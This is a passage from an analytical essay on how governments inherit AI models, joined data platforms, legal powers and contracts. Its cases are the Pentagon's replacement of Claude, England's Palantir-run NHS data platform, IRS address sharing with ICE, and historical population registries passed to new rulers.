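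Any replacement then had to pass security reviews before it could be used on a classified system, and testers had to check that it did what the military expected. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office on such a system takes months. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months, as Military Times reported in *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026).

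The third difficulty was that users had learned to work with Claude. Operators learn by trial and error which prompts a model handles badly and which answers need a second look. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. In March some users were delaying the switch, and others were preparing to switch back once the dispute ended. One official said that colleagues had gone back to querying large datasets by hand, in programs such as Excel.

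Forecasts made in the spring ranged from three months to a year and a half. The Pentagon's migration took a little over seven months, during a war. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, had said in March that even starting to move away from the Anthropic products in use in Iran would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The longest estimate was too pessimistic, at least for a department whose leaders were willing to push for speed. Saunders may have been right about the ordinary pace of certification, since Vincent describes this migration as fast-tracked.

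Little of the delay was specific to Claude. Agencies would have built up data feeds, approvals and habits around any model, and most of these belong to the state. An agency that has mapped its data feeds and written its tests can probably reuse much of that work for the next model. Kahn told the BBC that the delay showed these systems are "not just plug and play". That is true of a first removal, but the next one should be quicker.

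### The function outlived the supplier

The Pentagon case shows that a determined customer can remove one supplier, even from classified systems and in wartime. Conditions were favourable, because Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the move if the department wanted another vendor. The case is much weaker evidence about removing a model from a government that wants to keep it, since that government would control the same networks and have no reason to set a deadline.

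The military could still do the same work after the removal. A second company, Elon Musk's xAI, won approval for classified use the week of the ban, according to the NPR report *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems. In October Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said of Claude, "It's already been replaced," and claimed the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

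Sankar sells the platform, and the officials who went back to Excel in March would probably dispute that nothing suffered. But their trouble seems to have been temporary. In March an IT contractor called Anthropic's Claude the best and complained that Grok, xAI's model, gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster. Michael was defending his own policy, so his report of users' preferences should be discounted somewhat, though models do change a great deal in six months.

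Maven came out of the dispute stronger, and the Pentagon treated the platform as worth keeping but the model as replaceable. In March, while Maven still ran on Claude, the Pentagon was reportedly making the platform a "programme of record", a status that eases its adoption across the military, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). Palantir's Maven-related contracts have a potential value of more than $1 billion, at least five times the ceiling of Anthropic's agreement.

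Michael drew the same conclusion. He said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whoever made it, and that its first priority was now to have several. An agency that can switch between models loses less when one supplier leaves, so the dispute over one company's conditions has weakened the bargaining position of every company that might set conditions later.

The estimate of *s* depends on whether a supplier applies it to its own model or to what the state does with the model. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of staying in use through a term, while the function it serves has a 90% chance because substitutes exist. If each term has a 5% chance of bringing in a government that misuses the capability, the risk over five terms is 4.6% for the model and 16.9% for the function. A supplier worried about its reputation might look at the lower figure, but people whom a later government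 might track would care about the higher one.

The function would end only if every substitute became unavailable at the same time. Commercial suppliers might all refuse together, for instance after a coup, but a state that had already downloaded open weights would not need them. According to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, Sankar listed open-weight models among the Pentagon's replacements, including Nvidia's Nemotron. He also argued that an institution should be able to keep control of the weights when it needs to. This is sensible advice for any buyer, and it also prevents a supplier from later withdrawing the model.

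### Whether an old model is still worth having

The obvious objection is that models become outdated. A frozen copy may survive in a ministry for a decade, but its survival hardly matters if nobody would want to use it, so *s* for an isolated deployment should fall quickly.

Frontier models lose their lead quickly. On an index by the research institute Epoch AI, which combines scores from many tests, GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored about 126. The best model reached 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. On a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis, the top score rose from 53 to 58 during September 2026 alone. The Chinese company Xiaomi said that month that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the same index, the highest of any open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download. That put the best open model about 12 points behind the leader at the end of the month.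 The gap in points doesn't convert neatly into months, and scores on general tests are a poor guide to performance on any one task.

How much this matters depends on whether the task involves competing with others. A state that attacks or defends computer networks may face opponents with newer models, so its old model becomes less useful even though it works as before. Michael had this in mind when he asked what would have happened if the Pentagon's only model "hadn't kept up with the frontier". Amodei uses similar reasoning to argue for arming democracies.

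Reading people's messages mostly does not require a more advanced model than a rival has. A letter to a newspaper is no harder to classify because a better model exists in another country. Claude's work for the Pentagon was largely of this kind. Kahn told Scientific American in March that it worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software than an agent acting on its own, and that it turned large amounts of unstructured material into readable summaries. An office that monitored domestic critics would need much the same ability.

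GPT-4 offers a rough test of how long a model stays useful. By autumn 2026 it was three and a half years old, nearly the length of one presidential term, and far behind on every general index. It could still summarise, translate and sort text by topic or attitude. A government that inherited only a model of that age would make more mistakes than one with the latest system. It might also care less about them, because a list of suspected opponents can frighten people even if many of the names are wrong. False accusations matter more to a police force that has to prove its case in court.

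People under surveillance may adapt by switching to coded language or using AI to disguise their writing, and a model that is no longer updated would handle new slang worse each year. Encryption helps them more, because no model can read a message the state can't decrypt. But adapting takes effort and some awareness of being watched, and careful writing doesn't change most people's tax, travel and medical records.

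An isolated model also becomes dated because its training data doesn't cover later events. A connected platform largely makes up for this by supplying current records with each question, so the model only has to interpret them. The platform's servers will wear out and the software around the model will need security fixes, but the state or a contractor can do this maintenance without the developer. If the state has the weights and the staff, it can also retrain the model on recent material.

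A model's links to other software and data may matter more than its version. In September a US official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed the government systems' lack of links to other software. The Pentagon's general AI platform had no access to the official's inbox and no way to build agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. It also ran different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the links. Still, an older model with access to every case file could be more useful to a surveillance office than the newest model without it.

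The objection therefore holds for some uses but not others. Without updates, a model quickly becomes less useful for defending networks against a well-equipped rival state, one of the uses that usually persuade a company to sell. It loses its usefulness for sorting a population's records much more slowly. A supplier that stopped sending new versions to a government it had come to distrust would therefore weaken that government's defences against foreign attack well before it weakened the government's ability to watch its own citizens.

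## Joined databases, legal powers and staff that pass to the next government

The Pentagon could replace Claude within months because it kept Maven, the platform that fed military data to the model. Most of the work of building such a platform is connecting records. A government that inherits connected records can search them with whatever model it has, or with ordinary software.

### How a platform joins records

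Public bodies keep records in separate systems that different suppliers built at different times. England's National Health Service (NHS) has about 44,000 IT systems in 26,000 organisations, according to a count cited in *Why Palantir's UK Health Data System Matters Beyond Surveillance Fears* (Yan and Sethi, 2026). To join the records, engineers first write connectors, programs that read each system and pass its records to a shared platform. Somebody also has to find out what each system's fields mean. In one hospital, a column headed "status" may show whether a patient has gone home, while in another it may show whether a bill is unpaid.

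The platform then has to work out which records belong to the same person. This is simple where everyone has one identifier, such as the NHS's ten-digit patient number. Records from different departments often share no number, so the software compares names, dates of birth and addresses. England's roughly 58 million people have about 30,000 possible birth dates, so nearly 2,000 people share each one on average. Adding a postcode to the date of birth usually leaves a single candidate, because a postcode covers only a few dozen people. But the match may fail when someone has moved house, and a wrong match attaches one person's history to another.

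Engineers also agree on a common data model, a fixed set of categories such as person, address and appointment, and translate every source into it. Palantir calls this an ontology. Linking ten agencies pair by pair takes 45 links, while a common model takes ten translations, plus one for each agency added later. In the NHS platform, a "Person Ontology" gives each patient an identifier that works across databases. A code replaces the patient's name, but the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns that this kind of disguise can be reversed.

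Access rules determine which staff may see which records, and for what purpose. A discharge coordinator, for example, may see the records of patients on her own wards to plan their return home. These rules also apply to searches, dashboards and AI agents, and an agent can normally read whatever the account it runs under may see. According to a ministerial answer of August 2026, the NHS platform already has AI functions through a Palantir product (UK Parliament, 2026).

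Connecting and translating the data takes the most work. Alex Bores, a former Palantir employee who sits in the New York State Assembly, told the New York Times that organising the data was the difficult part, and that the engineers who went on site to make the connections by hand were the real source of value. Changing an access rule is much easier. Once somebody has authorised it, an administrator can add a new group of users and a new purpose in minutes, and those users benefit from years of matching. Adding another department's records takes one more connector and some matching, far less work than rebuilding the system.

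A technically easy change can still be unlawful, and it can still be detected. A good platform logs every search, whereas nobody can trace what happens to a spreadsheet that one agency emails to another. Careful access rules may therefore protect people better than scattered files do, as long as those in charge want the protection, since a government that intends misuse also controls the logs.

### England's Federated Data Platform

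In November 2023 NHS England, the body that runs the health service, awarded the contract for its Federated Data Platform, worth up to £330 million, to a consortium of Palantir, Accenture, PwC and two smaller partners. NHS England's *Contract explainer* gives a maximum term of seven years from March 2024, of which only the first three were firm. Ministers could then extend the contract by two years, and after that by one year twice. The platform runs on Foundry, a commercial Palantir product, and hospitals use it to schedule operations, plan discharges and manage waiting lists.

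Not all of the NHS uses the platform yet. NHS England counted 139 hospital trusts as live in June 2026, but 52 of them used none of its applications, according to an official cited in the London Review of Books and then in The Week's *Palantir's controversial NHS contract*. Greater Manchester's care board has refused to join and says its own technology is better. Ministers expect every provider and regional care board to be on the platform by 2028/29, according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026).

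In March 2026 Medact, a charity of health workers, warned that a current or future government could abuse the platform's data. Medact's *Concerns Regarding Palantir Technologies in NHS Data Systems* (2026) points out that Foundry works closely with Gotham, Palantir's product for police and armed forces, and that the platform could make it easier for the Home Office, the interior ministry, to access patients' records. Medact also campaigns against the contract on other grounds, including Palantir's work for the Israeli military.

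NHS England replies that the health service controls the platform. In data protection law, Palantir is only a processor, a company that handles data on its customer's instructions. Each hospital trust decides who may use its own copy of the platform. Palantir may not sell the data or train AI on it, and NHS England owns the common data model. Officials say the platform's products do not process immigration or residency status, according to NHS England's *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026), the minutes of a February meeting.

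LBC reported that Palantir told the Guardian it had "no intention of and no means of using the data" in the way Medact suggested, and that doing so would be illegal and a breach of contract. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir in the UK and Europe, has compared his firm's access to NHS data with Microsoft's access to what people write in Word, and says Palantir has no access to patients' medical records, according to City AM's *Palantir boss rebuts Polanski's wild NHS claims*.

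These are good answers to the fear that Palantir might take the data for itself. They are weaker against Medact's other fear, because whoever controls the customer also controls the software and can give the processor new instructions. The separate copies held by trusts are a real obstacle, since a government would have to persuade or compel many organisations, or make do with the national data. But ministers are reducing the number of bodies that could refuse. In March 2025 the government announced that it would abolish NHS England and move its functions into the health department.

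The missing immigration status is also less of a safeguard than it appears. The Home Office already knows whom it wants to remove but often lacks their current addresses, which health records are likely to contain.

Outsiders would find it hard to notice a change in access, because they struggle to find out what access exists now. In 2023 the health secretary told MPs that family doctors' data would not be part of the platform. By April 2026 the NHS acknowledged on a web page that some of the platform's data might have come from family doctors' records through hospitals. In June a health minister apologised because NHS England had given the National Data Guardian, an independent watchdog, incorrect information about access to the platform. Digital Health's *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* (2026) reports that the minister called it a documentation error that did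 not affect the safeguards.

Tom Bartlett, an NHS technologist who worked on the platform and has defended it, agrees with part of the critics' case. He told Yan and Sethi that even if the health service removed Palantir, "the danger remains", because a government might still connect health records to the Home Office. But he asked whether the NHS should keep its data in such a bad state that nobody could use it for good or ill. A government can also misdirect health records without a platform. Under an agreement that took effect in 2017, the Home Office obtained patients' addresses from the NHS's data body for immigration enforcement. Ministers backed down in 2018 after doctors and MPs objected.

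### The "clear public mandate"

In March 2026 Mosley told the Observer that Palantir would carry out a plan to use NHS data in immigration enforcement if Reform UK, the right-wing party led by Nigel Farage, won an election with a "clear public mandate" for it, according to Takver (2026) in *Nigel Farage wants to build a British ICE*. Novara Media's *'Evil' Palantir Should Be Nowhere Near the NHS, Staff Say* gives the same account. Mosley said that respecting democratic decisions would take the company into "delivering some very controversial things".

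Reform's plan, published in August 2025, proposes a deportation agency with a data centre that would share information automatically between public and private bodies. *Ready for Farage?* (Colbert, 2026) recounts that the Telegraph later described a nerve centre combining records from the Home Office, police, NHS, tax authority, vehicle licensing agency and banks.

Mosley's statement and Palantir's reply to Medact are compatible if the reply describes the current law and contract, and the statement describes what would follow if a new government changed them. The company told Colbert, as a general reason, that unelected technology firms should not choose between the policies of different elected governments. It added that US immigration authorities had used its software since the Obama administration.

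But Palantir does decline some work from elected governments. In October 2025, days after the Labour government proposed mandatory digital identity for workers, Mosley said that his firm would not bid. Prospect reported that he had personal concerns and objected that the policy "wasn't in the manifesto". To its credit, the company therefore applies its test to governments of different parties.

The test is flawed because it considers how a policy was adopted and ignores what the policy does. A party could campaign openly on investigating the charities that criticise it, win, and pass the test. It is also not obvious when a mandate is clear, since Labour won nearly two thirds of the seats in 2024 with about a third of the vote. A supplier that follows the test offers no protection against misuse that a winning party promised in advance. But many people would object just as strongly to a foreign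 company overruling a British election, which is a good reason to put the limits in law.

Campaigners say recent legal changes have weakened those limits. The Labour government's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers alter parts of data protection law by statutory instrument, a form of secondary legislation that receives little scrutiny. The House of Commons last voted one down in 1979. Mariano delli Santi of the Open Rights Group called the Act "a loaded gun" for Reform, in words close to Justice Jackson's. Under Reform's plan, its data centre would use "powers granted by the new legislation".

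A Labour spokesperson told Takver that this was a "false claim", since organisations still need a lawful basis for using data and Parliament would have to approve any change to the rules. Takver replies that, under the ICO's guidance, an organisation that receives a request from a public authority does not have to decide whether the authority needs the data. That guidance matters more for private holders such as banks than for hospitals, which also owe patients a duty of confidence. The Act has therefore lowered the barriers unevenly, and a government with a majority in Parliament could lower the rest by passing another Act.

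### The decision not to use the break clause

Ministers could leave Palantir's NHS contract when its first term ended in early 2027. The government began a full review under political pressure to leave, according to *UK reviewing Palantir's NHS contract amid pressure to use break clause* (2026), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg in June. Two committees of MPs recommended ending the contract that month. But by early November, the Financial Times was reporting that the review had found it impractical to arrange a replacement within four months.

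The campaign group Foxglove thought this was a poor reason. Hegarty (2026) argued in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract* that nobody had to replace the software in four months, because Palantir must provide up to 24 months of bridging support if the contract ends. But bridging support keeps the old system running without supplying a new one, and an NHS data worker told Novara that the team's reports and dashboards would stop working without the platform.

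On 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith told MPs that Palantir's NHS contract would run until March 2029, two years beyond the break point. The government will open a tender for a replacement in the second half of 2027 and expects the process to take about 18 months, according to The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029*. Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, gives the same dates. Frith said he wanted less dependence on any single supplier, but did not say whether Palantir could bid.

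A tender that opens after September 2027 and takes 18 months will finish after the contract ends. If the bridging clause also applies in 2029, Palantir could still be running the platform in 2031. The next general election is due by August 2029, just after every hospital is supposed to have joined. The winner will probably inherit the platform at its most complete, whether Palantir or another supplier runs it. The platform has already passed from a Conservative government to a Labour one, and then to a second Labour prime minister, without anyone rebuilding it.

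### American tax records

In the United States, a new administration has already redirected records on a large scale without needing a new platform. Congress tightened the confidentiality of tax returns in 1976, after President Nixon's White House sought its opponents' tax files. Section 6103 of the tax code makes returns confidential unless an exception applies. Since 1996, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has issued taxpayer numbers to people who cannot get a Social Security number, including many immigrants to whom it promised confidentiality.

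One exception lets federal officers investigating a crime unrelated to tax ask for limited information about a particular person. On 7 April 2025 the IRS and the Department of Homeland Security signed an agreement to use this exception for immigration cases, and the acting head of the IRS decided within days to leave. In June, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS could match only about 47,000 of them, and sent ICE those addresses in August. Officials had interpreted an exception for individual investigations as permission for a bulk transfer, without any change to the statute by Congress.

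Courts disagreed about whether the IRS could share addresses with ICE. In November 2025 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, in Washington, suspended the IRS's policy because it probably broke section 6103, which requires the requesting agency to supply each person's address. In February 2026 Judge Indira Talwani, in Boston, barred ICE from using the addresses it had already received. Later that month, in a separate case, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to block the agreement. Two days after that, Kollar-Kotelly wrote that the IRS had broken the confidentiality law about 42,695 times. These rulings were preliminary and did not settle the question.

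The rulings show that a specific statute gives judges a rule to enforce, even against a determined administration. But ICE had already held the addresses for more than three months before the first order and six months before the order that restricted their use. A court can forbid an agency to act on a list, but it is much harder to establish that no officer has copied or remembered it.

The two agencies compared lists that had never shared a reliable identifier and failed to match more than 96% of the names. If a platform had already linked their records, the same legal decision would probably have exposed far more people. The IRS is among the agencies that have hired Palantir for data integration projects, according to Techdirt's *How Palantir Is Mapping Everyone's Data For The Government* (2025).

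### Contracts, analysts and habits of use

A later government also inherits contracts. *One end date is not an exit*, a post in europeanpowell's personal newsletter, lists 34 Palantir contracts, extensions and trials in the British public sector. By the author's count, 20 date from Conservative governments and seven from the Labour government that took office in July 2024. Labour's largest award, a £240.6 million defence agreement signed without competition in December 2025, runs to March 2029. Colbert found that seven suppliers to the US Department of Homeland Security, including makers of phone-cracking and social media monitoring software, hold or have held British public contracts.

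Few of these contracts are sinister in themselves, and police use the software to unlock phones in murder cases. But a new minister can extend a contract with an approved supplier much faster than a department can run a new competition, and with less publicity. British immigration officers also have a recent power to seize migrants' phones without arresting them. A later government would therefore inherit the legal power, the software and an existing contract with the supplier.

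NHS England says that its own employees build and maintain many of the platform's products, which makes the health service less dependent on Palantir. That is good procurement, but it also means the government has less to fear if the supplier refuses to help. Staff can still provide some protection. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, has said it will tell members to limit their use of the platform because of Palantir's involvement. But the departure of the IRS's acting head didn't stop the agreement there, and a new government can replace senior officials faster than it can train analysts.

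Habits of use matter because people who know a tool exists ask for more access to it. Under President Obama, ICE's investigations branch used Palantir software mainly against trafficking and smuggling. After Donald Trump took office in 2017, officials tried to give ICE's deportation branch access, according to Bores, a former Palantir employee and a critic of the company. Still, he describes an ordinary bureaucratic process, in which one part of an agency sees that another has a useful system and asks for access.

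### What error rates limit and what they leave alone

The harm a later government could do also depends on whether the software works. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, the political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that prediction errors keep the perfect police state "mathematically out of reach". Any system that labels people as risky needs a threshold. A low threshold leads the police to harass innocent people and create new opponents, while a high one leads them to miss real threats.

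The problem is worst when the people sought are rare. Let *b* be the share of the population who are real targets, *h* the share of them that the software catches, and *f* the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged people who are real targets is then

*bh* / [*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*].

Anastasopoulos and Lian give the example of software that is 99% accurate screening a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If that means *h* is 99% and *f* is 1%, the police get ten correct names and about 10,000 wrong ones. Improving this result takes better evidence rather than better computers, and joined records can supply such evidence. Suppose instead that one person in 10,000 is a target and the police act only when two independent indicators agree, each with the same error rates. Only one innocent person in 10,000 is flagged, and about half the names are correct.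 Real indicators are seldom independent, so the gain would be smaller.

The argument also assumes that the targets are few. That is true of people planning violence, but supporters of the opposition are a large part of the population. If 5% of people belong to the group a government wants to identify, software with the same error rates is correct for about 84% of the people it flags.

Anastasopoulos and Lian add that surveillance makes the data it collects worse, because frightened citizens use coded language and leave their phones at home, and local officials adjust the figures to please their superiors. Most of their examples come from states that were already authoritarian. A later government in a former democracy would start with better data, because people created the records before they had a reason to hide anything. For example, immigrants gave the IRS their home addresses.

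They also allow an exception that covers much of what a joined database does. AI can reliably confirm who somebody is when the state already has a suspect. Finding a known person requires a search but no prediction, and its errors come from bad matches or old addresses. The same is true of searching a known critic's tax, medical and travel records for something to embarrass or prosecute them with. A ban on predictive policing would not cover either search.

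Anastasopoulos and Lian use an episode from China to show that such systems are brittle, but it also shows this danger. During the pandemic, China gave its citizens colour-coded health passes. In 2022, after a banking scandal in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. The officials did not need to predict who might protest, because they had a list of people with a grievance and a system, built for public health, that could keep those people at home. The episode became public and damaged trust in the passes, as one would expect from the error-rate argument. It still fits the definition of misuse, because the target was dissent.

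Mapping contacts falls between searching and predicting. Palantir's Gotham can start from one person and add associates from arrest logs, vehicle sightings and messages, according to Techdirt. The first step, from an organiser to the people she calls most often, is nearly as factual as looking up an address, and it can be enough for a government that wants to break up a protest movement to do a good deal of damage. The map becomes less reliable as it grows. If each person has 50 contacts, two steps from one organiser can reach 2,500 people, most of whom have done nothing of interest.

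## What happened when earlier surveillance systems changed hands

Governments kept records on whole populations long before software could link them, and rulers whom the record-keepers never expected later used some of those records. Arguments about inherited surveillance often include the Dutch population registry, the US census, Iran's secret police, and the databases that the United States and its allies left in Afghanistan. The inherited system contributed much more to the harm in some of these cases than in others.

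### The Dutch population registry

Dutch officials built their register to simplify local government and to supply statisticians. According to *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001), H. W. Methorst, the head of the national statistics office, reported in 1938 that a system to follow each resident "from cradle to grave" was progressing rapidly. He also hoped to use statistics to plan and improve the population, an ordinary idea at the time according to DataEthics' *Population Improvement 2.0*. His colleague J. L. Lentz introduced a personal index card for the register, which also recorded religion.

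Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940 and took over the register and the officials who ran it. EHRI's *General Introduction Part II*, part of an online course on the Holocaust, explains that the occupiers of the Netherlands, Belgium and France left everyday administration to local civil servants wherever they could. The Nazis defined Jews by their grandparents, so the register's entry for religion didn't give them all the information they wanted. In January 1941 Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who headed the occupation government, ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register.

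*The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) reports that hardly anyone refused the order to register. The order produced 160,820 registrations, and the Nazis counted 140,001 of these people as Jews. Officials copied the answers onto the existing cards. The central registration office, with 25 typists from the Jewish Council, then made a separate card catalogue of Jews and gave one copy to the German agency that chose whom to deport. This took months, so the German security police also ordered municipalities to send in their own lists. Trains to the death camps began leaving in July 1942. From that September, about half of the people summoned in Amsterdam didn't report, so the police needed their addresses to fetch them from home.

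A much smaller share of Jews survived in the Netherlands than in Belgium or France. The table gives Croes's survival figures and Griffioen and Zeller's estimates, from *The Netherlands*, of the role of local police.

| Country | Jewish population | Share who survived | Share of deported Jews whom local police arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 140,000 | 27% | One in four |
| Belgium | 66,000 | 60% | One in six |
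| France | 320,000 | 75% | Two in three |

Historians disagree about how far the registry explains this gap. J. C. H. Blom argued in 1989 that the efficiency of the Dutch bureaucracy mattered most, above all its nearly complete population register and hard-to-forge identity cards. Belgians and French people had a tradition of evading the state, and their registers were less efficient. Griffioen and Zeller put more weight on the German police, who controlled the deportations almost alone in the Netherlands and could therefore deceive people, for example by issuing tens of thousands of temporary exemptions and later withdrawing them one by one. In Belgium, violent raids frightened people into hiding early. Organised help for people in hiding developed in the Netherlands only in the spring of 1943, when most Dutch Jews had already gone.

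Croes doubts that the registry explains much. Officials registered Jews in the same way everywhere, yet survival ranged from 20% in the province of Drenthe to 56% in Zeeland. Among places with at least 100 Jewish residents, it ranged from 12% in Winschoten to 68% in Blaricum. He concludes that registration made the persecution easier at best and cannot account for the low national rate. The local figures show that registration alone didn't doom anyone, but it could still have lowered survival in every Dutch town. Croes's figures are consistent with this, because no Dutch province reached the Belgian average. However, German police control and the late growth of the resistance were also largely national, and three countries are too few to separate the causes.

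Croes's preferred explanation is the ferocity of the hunt for people in hiding. By his estimates, at least 28,000 Jews hid in the Netherlands and at least 12,000 of them were caught, or 43%. In Belgium the police caught at most 8,240 of about 30,000, or 27%. At the Belgian rate, about 4,300 more people would have survived in the Netherlands. That is 3% of the Dutch Jewish population, while the gap between the two countries is 33 percentage points. Even if the true Dutch numbers are several thousand higher, as he suspects, the hunt explains only a small part of the gap. Most of it arose because a far smaller proportion of Dutch Jews went into hiding. One plausible reason is a register that held their addresses and could expose a forged card.

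As further evidence of the registry's role in the deaths, Seltzer and Anderson note that refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and suggest that the best explanation is that the refugees avoided registration. The lower rate is hard to reconcile with Croes, who found that across the country as a whole, Jews of Dutch and German nationality survived at similar rates, though Jews of other nationalities survived at a higher rate. The registry probably made deportation faster and hiding harder, but nobody has measured by how much.

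### The US census of 1940

The United States counts its population every ten years to share out seats in Congress, and the 1940 census also asked about race. A 1929 law limited the answers to statistical purposes and forbade any use that harmed the person who gave them. Census officials supplied the data to the army while Franklin Roosevelt was still president, so it changed hands without a change of government.

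Anderson and Seltzer, in *Discussion* (2006), reconstruct how individual census answers lost their legal protection. In late 1939 the Justice Department and military intelligence drafted a bill to open the answers to investigators. The census director opposed it, and they dropped it early in 1940. A year later the director had to retire. Within days of taking over, his successor, J. C. Capt, was working on a similar bill. It passed the Senate but stalled in the House. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Capt asked for an executive order but did not get one. He then had the change added to the Second War Powers Act, which became law in March 1942.

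The Census Bureau had started helping before then. It published figures on Japanese Americans two days after the attack, gave the army counts for small districts in January, and sent a senior statistician to San Francisco in February to help with the removal. It also supplied maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived in each city block. Kenneth Prewitt, who later ran the bureau, says in LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible* that this information showed the army which blocks to go to, though it identified no individual. The army removed more than 110,000 people from the West Coast.

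For decades the Census Bureau claimed that it had never handed over names. Raymond Okamura disputed this in *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*, a statement to the federal commission that investigated the internment. In 2007 Seltzer and Anderson produced records showing that the bureau had given the Secret Service the names and addresses of 79 Japanese Americans in the Washington area, for an inquiry into possible threats to the president. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that the disclosure was legal under the wartime act.

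The census data probably mattered less than the Dutch registry did. The army's orders covered everyone of Japanese ancestry in the region, and most people obeyed them. Census maps helped the army plan, and one senator pointed out that the army could check its list of evacuees against the census to see whom it had missed. Without the census, the army could still have found the main Japanese American districts, but more slowly. The case is more useful as evidence of how long a confidentiality law lasts. This one held while the census director defended it, and fell little more than a year after the government replaced him.

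### The Shah's secret police

Iran's monarch, Mohammad Reza Shah, set up the security service SAVAK with American help in 1957 to suppress communists and other opponents. The most common estimate is that it had about 5,000 full-time staff, though some estimates are several times higher, and it relied on many more informers. It censored publications, watched students abroad and tortured prisoners.

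Iran's parliament voted to dissolve SAVAK, the Shah's secret police, in early February 1979, days before the revolution brought Ayatollah Khomeini's supporters to power. The new rulers, who had been among SAVAK's targets, executed several of its chiefs, including Nematollah Nassiri, and used captured files to expose its informers. But they kept Evin prison in Tehran, which still holds political prisoners. A new service, usually called SAVAMA, hired some of SAVAK's former officers, especially those with foreign intelligence experience, and in 1984 the state combined its intelligence work in a ministry. Accounts differ on how many officers stayed. Some credit Hossein Fardoust, a childhood friend of the Shah and former deputy head of SAVAK, with building the new service, but others doubt he had much influence.

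Repression became far worse under the new rulers. Ervand Abrahamian's *Tortured Confessions* (1999) counts fewer than 100 executions of political prisoners between 1971 and 1979 and more than 7,900 between 1981 and 1985. The new government inherited prisons and techniques, but it supplied most of the staff and information itself, so SAVAK's legacy does not explain the increase. Revolutionary committees and the Revolutionary Guards, both created in 1979, did much of the arresting, and they found people through neighbours, mosques and interrogation. Many of their victims had joined opposition groups only after the revolution, so SAVAK's files would have been little use against them. A government with enough committed supporters can build a secret police quickly, which suggests that refusing to hand one over would sometimes achieve little.

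### Afghan biometric and pay databases

The United States and its allies built several identity systems in Afghanistan after 2001. Soldiers used handheld scanners to record fingerprints, irises and faces, mainly to spot insurgents and vet recruits. A payroll database, used from 2016, was meant to keep donors from paying wages that commanders had been drawing for nonexistent "ghost" soldiers. *This is the real story of the Afghan biometric databases abandoned to the Taliban* (Guo and Noori, MIT Technology Review, 2021) reports that the payroll database held about half a million records, covering every member of the army and police. Each record had at least 40 fields, including the names of the person's father and grandfather and of the tribal elders who had vouched for the recruit.

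The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021 and gained control of the ministries where these systems ran, along with some of the scanners. Guo and Noori thought the Afghan government's own databases were more dangerous than the scanners, which had alarmed the press most, because a scanner normally had to consult a larger American database that the Taliban didn't hold. But a scanner could also store records itself. In 2022 members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, bought used American military scanners online and found the names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people on one of them.

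There is some evidence that the Taliban have used such tools. Journalists reported in 2016 and 2017 that fighters were stopping buses and scanning passengers' fingerprints to find members of the security forces, well before the Taliban controlled any ministry. A Taliban commander told Zenger News in August 2021 that his unit was using American scanners to identify people who had worked with foreign forces. In *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* (2022), Human Rights Watch quoted a former military commander who said his Taliban captors took his fingerprints and scanned his irises.

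None of this shows how often a database led the Taliban to a victim. The commander who spoke to Zenger News had a reason to exaggerate, since people who believe the Taliban can identify them may stay quiet. Scanning a prisoner's eyes shows that his captors collect data, but not that they found a match. No investigator has published search logs from the captured systems or traced a killing to a record in one of them. Nobody has been able to compare how former soldiers with records in the payroll database fared against those without, which would be informative.

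Meanwhile the Taliban had simpler ways of finding people. *"No Forgiveness for People Like You"* (Human Rights Watch, 2021) documents the killing or disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces in the first two and a half months of Taliban rule. The Taliban had told surrendering units to register for letters guaranteeing their safety, and then seized some of those who came. They also used employment records that the old government had left behind. The United Nations mission in Afghanistan counted at least 218 extrajudicial killings of former officials and soldiers by June 2023, but its count doesn't show how the killers identified them. Many people in small towns would have known who had served in the police, so the data was probably most dangerous to people who had moved to a city where nobody knew them.

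### What the four cases can't show

Three of these systems passed to new rulers through conquest or revolution, and the fourth stayed under the same president. None changed hands through an election, so the cases are a better guide to what happens after a seizure of power than after an ordinary change of government.

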